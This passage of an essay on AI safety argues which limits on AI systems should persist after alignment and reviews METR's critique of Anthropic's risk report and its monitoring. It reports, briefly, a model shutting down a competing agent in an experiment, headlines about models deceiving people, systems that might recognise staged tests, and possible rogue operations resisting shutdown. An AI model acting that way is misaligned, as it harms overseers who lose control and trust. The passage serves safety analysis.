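Stix and colleagues think society will still need some limits after full alignment, because alignment would not prevent the pure malfunctions they expect. For example, when users asked the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 about a certain rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead, an error that nobody intended and that reflected no hidden goal. Stix and colleagues think that once AI systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe by malfunctioning, safety requires "perennial suspension", in which testing, monitoring, restrictions and emergency plans hold off the disaster indefinitely. Every change to a system or its surroundings would require a new risk assessment.

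Nobody could prove a serious malfunction impossible. But the conclusion that society would almost certainly face loss of control eventually is less certain, because it depends on how quickly the risk falls. For example, people live with aircraft and power stations that could fail, and make them safer as they learn.

The argument also supports some limits better than others. A spending cap, a backup or a gradual release protects against mistakes as well as deliberate harm. Withholding information from a system, or treating its research as possible sabotage, makes sense only if the system may be working against people. Full alignment would make the second kind of limit unnecessary, but much of the first kind would stay in place, just as a hospital limits the doses that even its most trusted staff can give.

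### What would justify lifting a limit

There are several reasons to think that a model is safe, and they don't all support giving it more freedom:

| Reason for thinking the model safe | What the reason supports |
|---|---|
| It isn't able to do serious harm | Looser limits for this model, to be reconsidered whenever its abilities or tools improve |
| Its limits would stop it | Keeping the limits |
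| It wouldn't try | Lifting the limits that guard against hostility, if the evidence still holds without them |

A system's good record under restrictions may show only that the restrictions work, though it is often offered as proof that the system no longer needs them. Evidence about what the system would do without them is much harder to get. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the underlying problem "generalization without room for mistakes". People need a system to reject opportunities to cause a catastrophe, but they can't safely test it with a real one. They can stage a fake one, but the system may recognise that it is fake.

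The evidence will therefore always be indirect, and how much a developer needs should depend on whether people could repair a mistake. Anthropic already assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately in its risk report. If the hospital's scheduling agent wants to install its own changes in one clinic, a few weeks of checked work and a tested backup may be enough. Lifting a limit that prevents irreversible damage should require much more:

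- Several methods of different kinds find no sign of misalignment, including tests that the developer kept in reserve.
- The same methods catch nearly all the misaligned models that a well-informed team has planted.
- The developer has predicted how the system will behave after each small loosening, and the predictions have come true.
- People can restore the limit quickly if they were wrong.
- Reviewers who don't depend on the developer have seen the evidence and agree.

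No system has yet met such a standard in public, and Anthropic's rules don't set one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy now relies on the company making a strong argument for safety in periodic risk reports. Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best recent test of such an argument is METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called the risk from misalignment very low but not fully negligible in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's Japanese news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one controlled experiment,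 Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent.

Anthropic's case combined all three reasons. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm. If a model did turn out to be misaligned throughout, Anthropic thought safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to work.

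Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

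This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers say no conclusion changed. An overseer with deeper access might have found the safeguards better or worse than the reviewers did.

If METR is right, the low rating justifies using these models under their present limits, but it doesn't support lifting those limits, and it will stop applying as the models improve. METR's *June 2026 progress report* had already found that the agents of early 2026 couldn't have sustained a large rogue operation against an active investigation, and it predicted that operations harder to shut down would become more plausible within months.

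Those improvements are arriving faster. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, based on benchmark progress in one year that matched the previous two. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the speed-up may apply only to clearly specified tasks, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At double the pace, a review published three months after the models it covers is as out of date as one published six months after would have been before.

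Anthropic's warning system may already be lagging behind its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

When safety depends on a model's weakness, each gain in ability reduces the safety margin, so limits should tighten with each stronger model unless the evidence of its alignment improves at least as quickly. Somebody also has to examine that evidence in time. Under an October agreement between METR and Anthropic, METR's researchers get the same access as Anthropic's employees, which should let them examine it much more closely. But Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic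 grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that the six people involved can audit a whole frontier company. He thinks their number should grow with the models' abilities.
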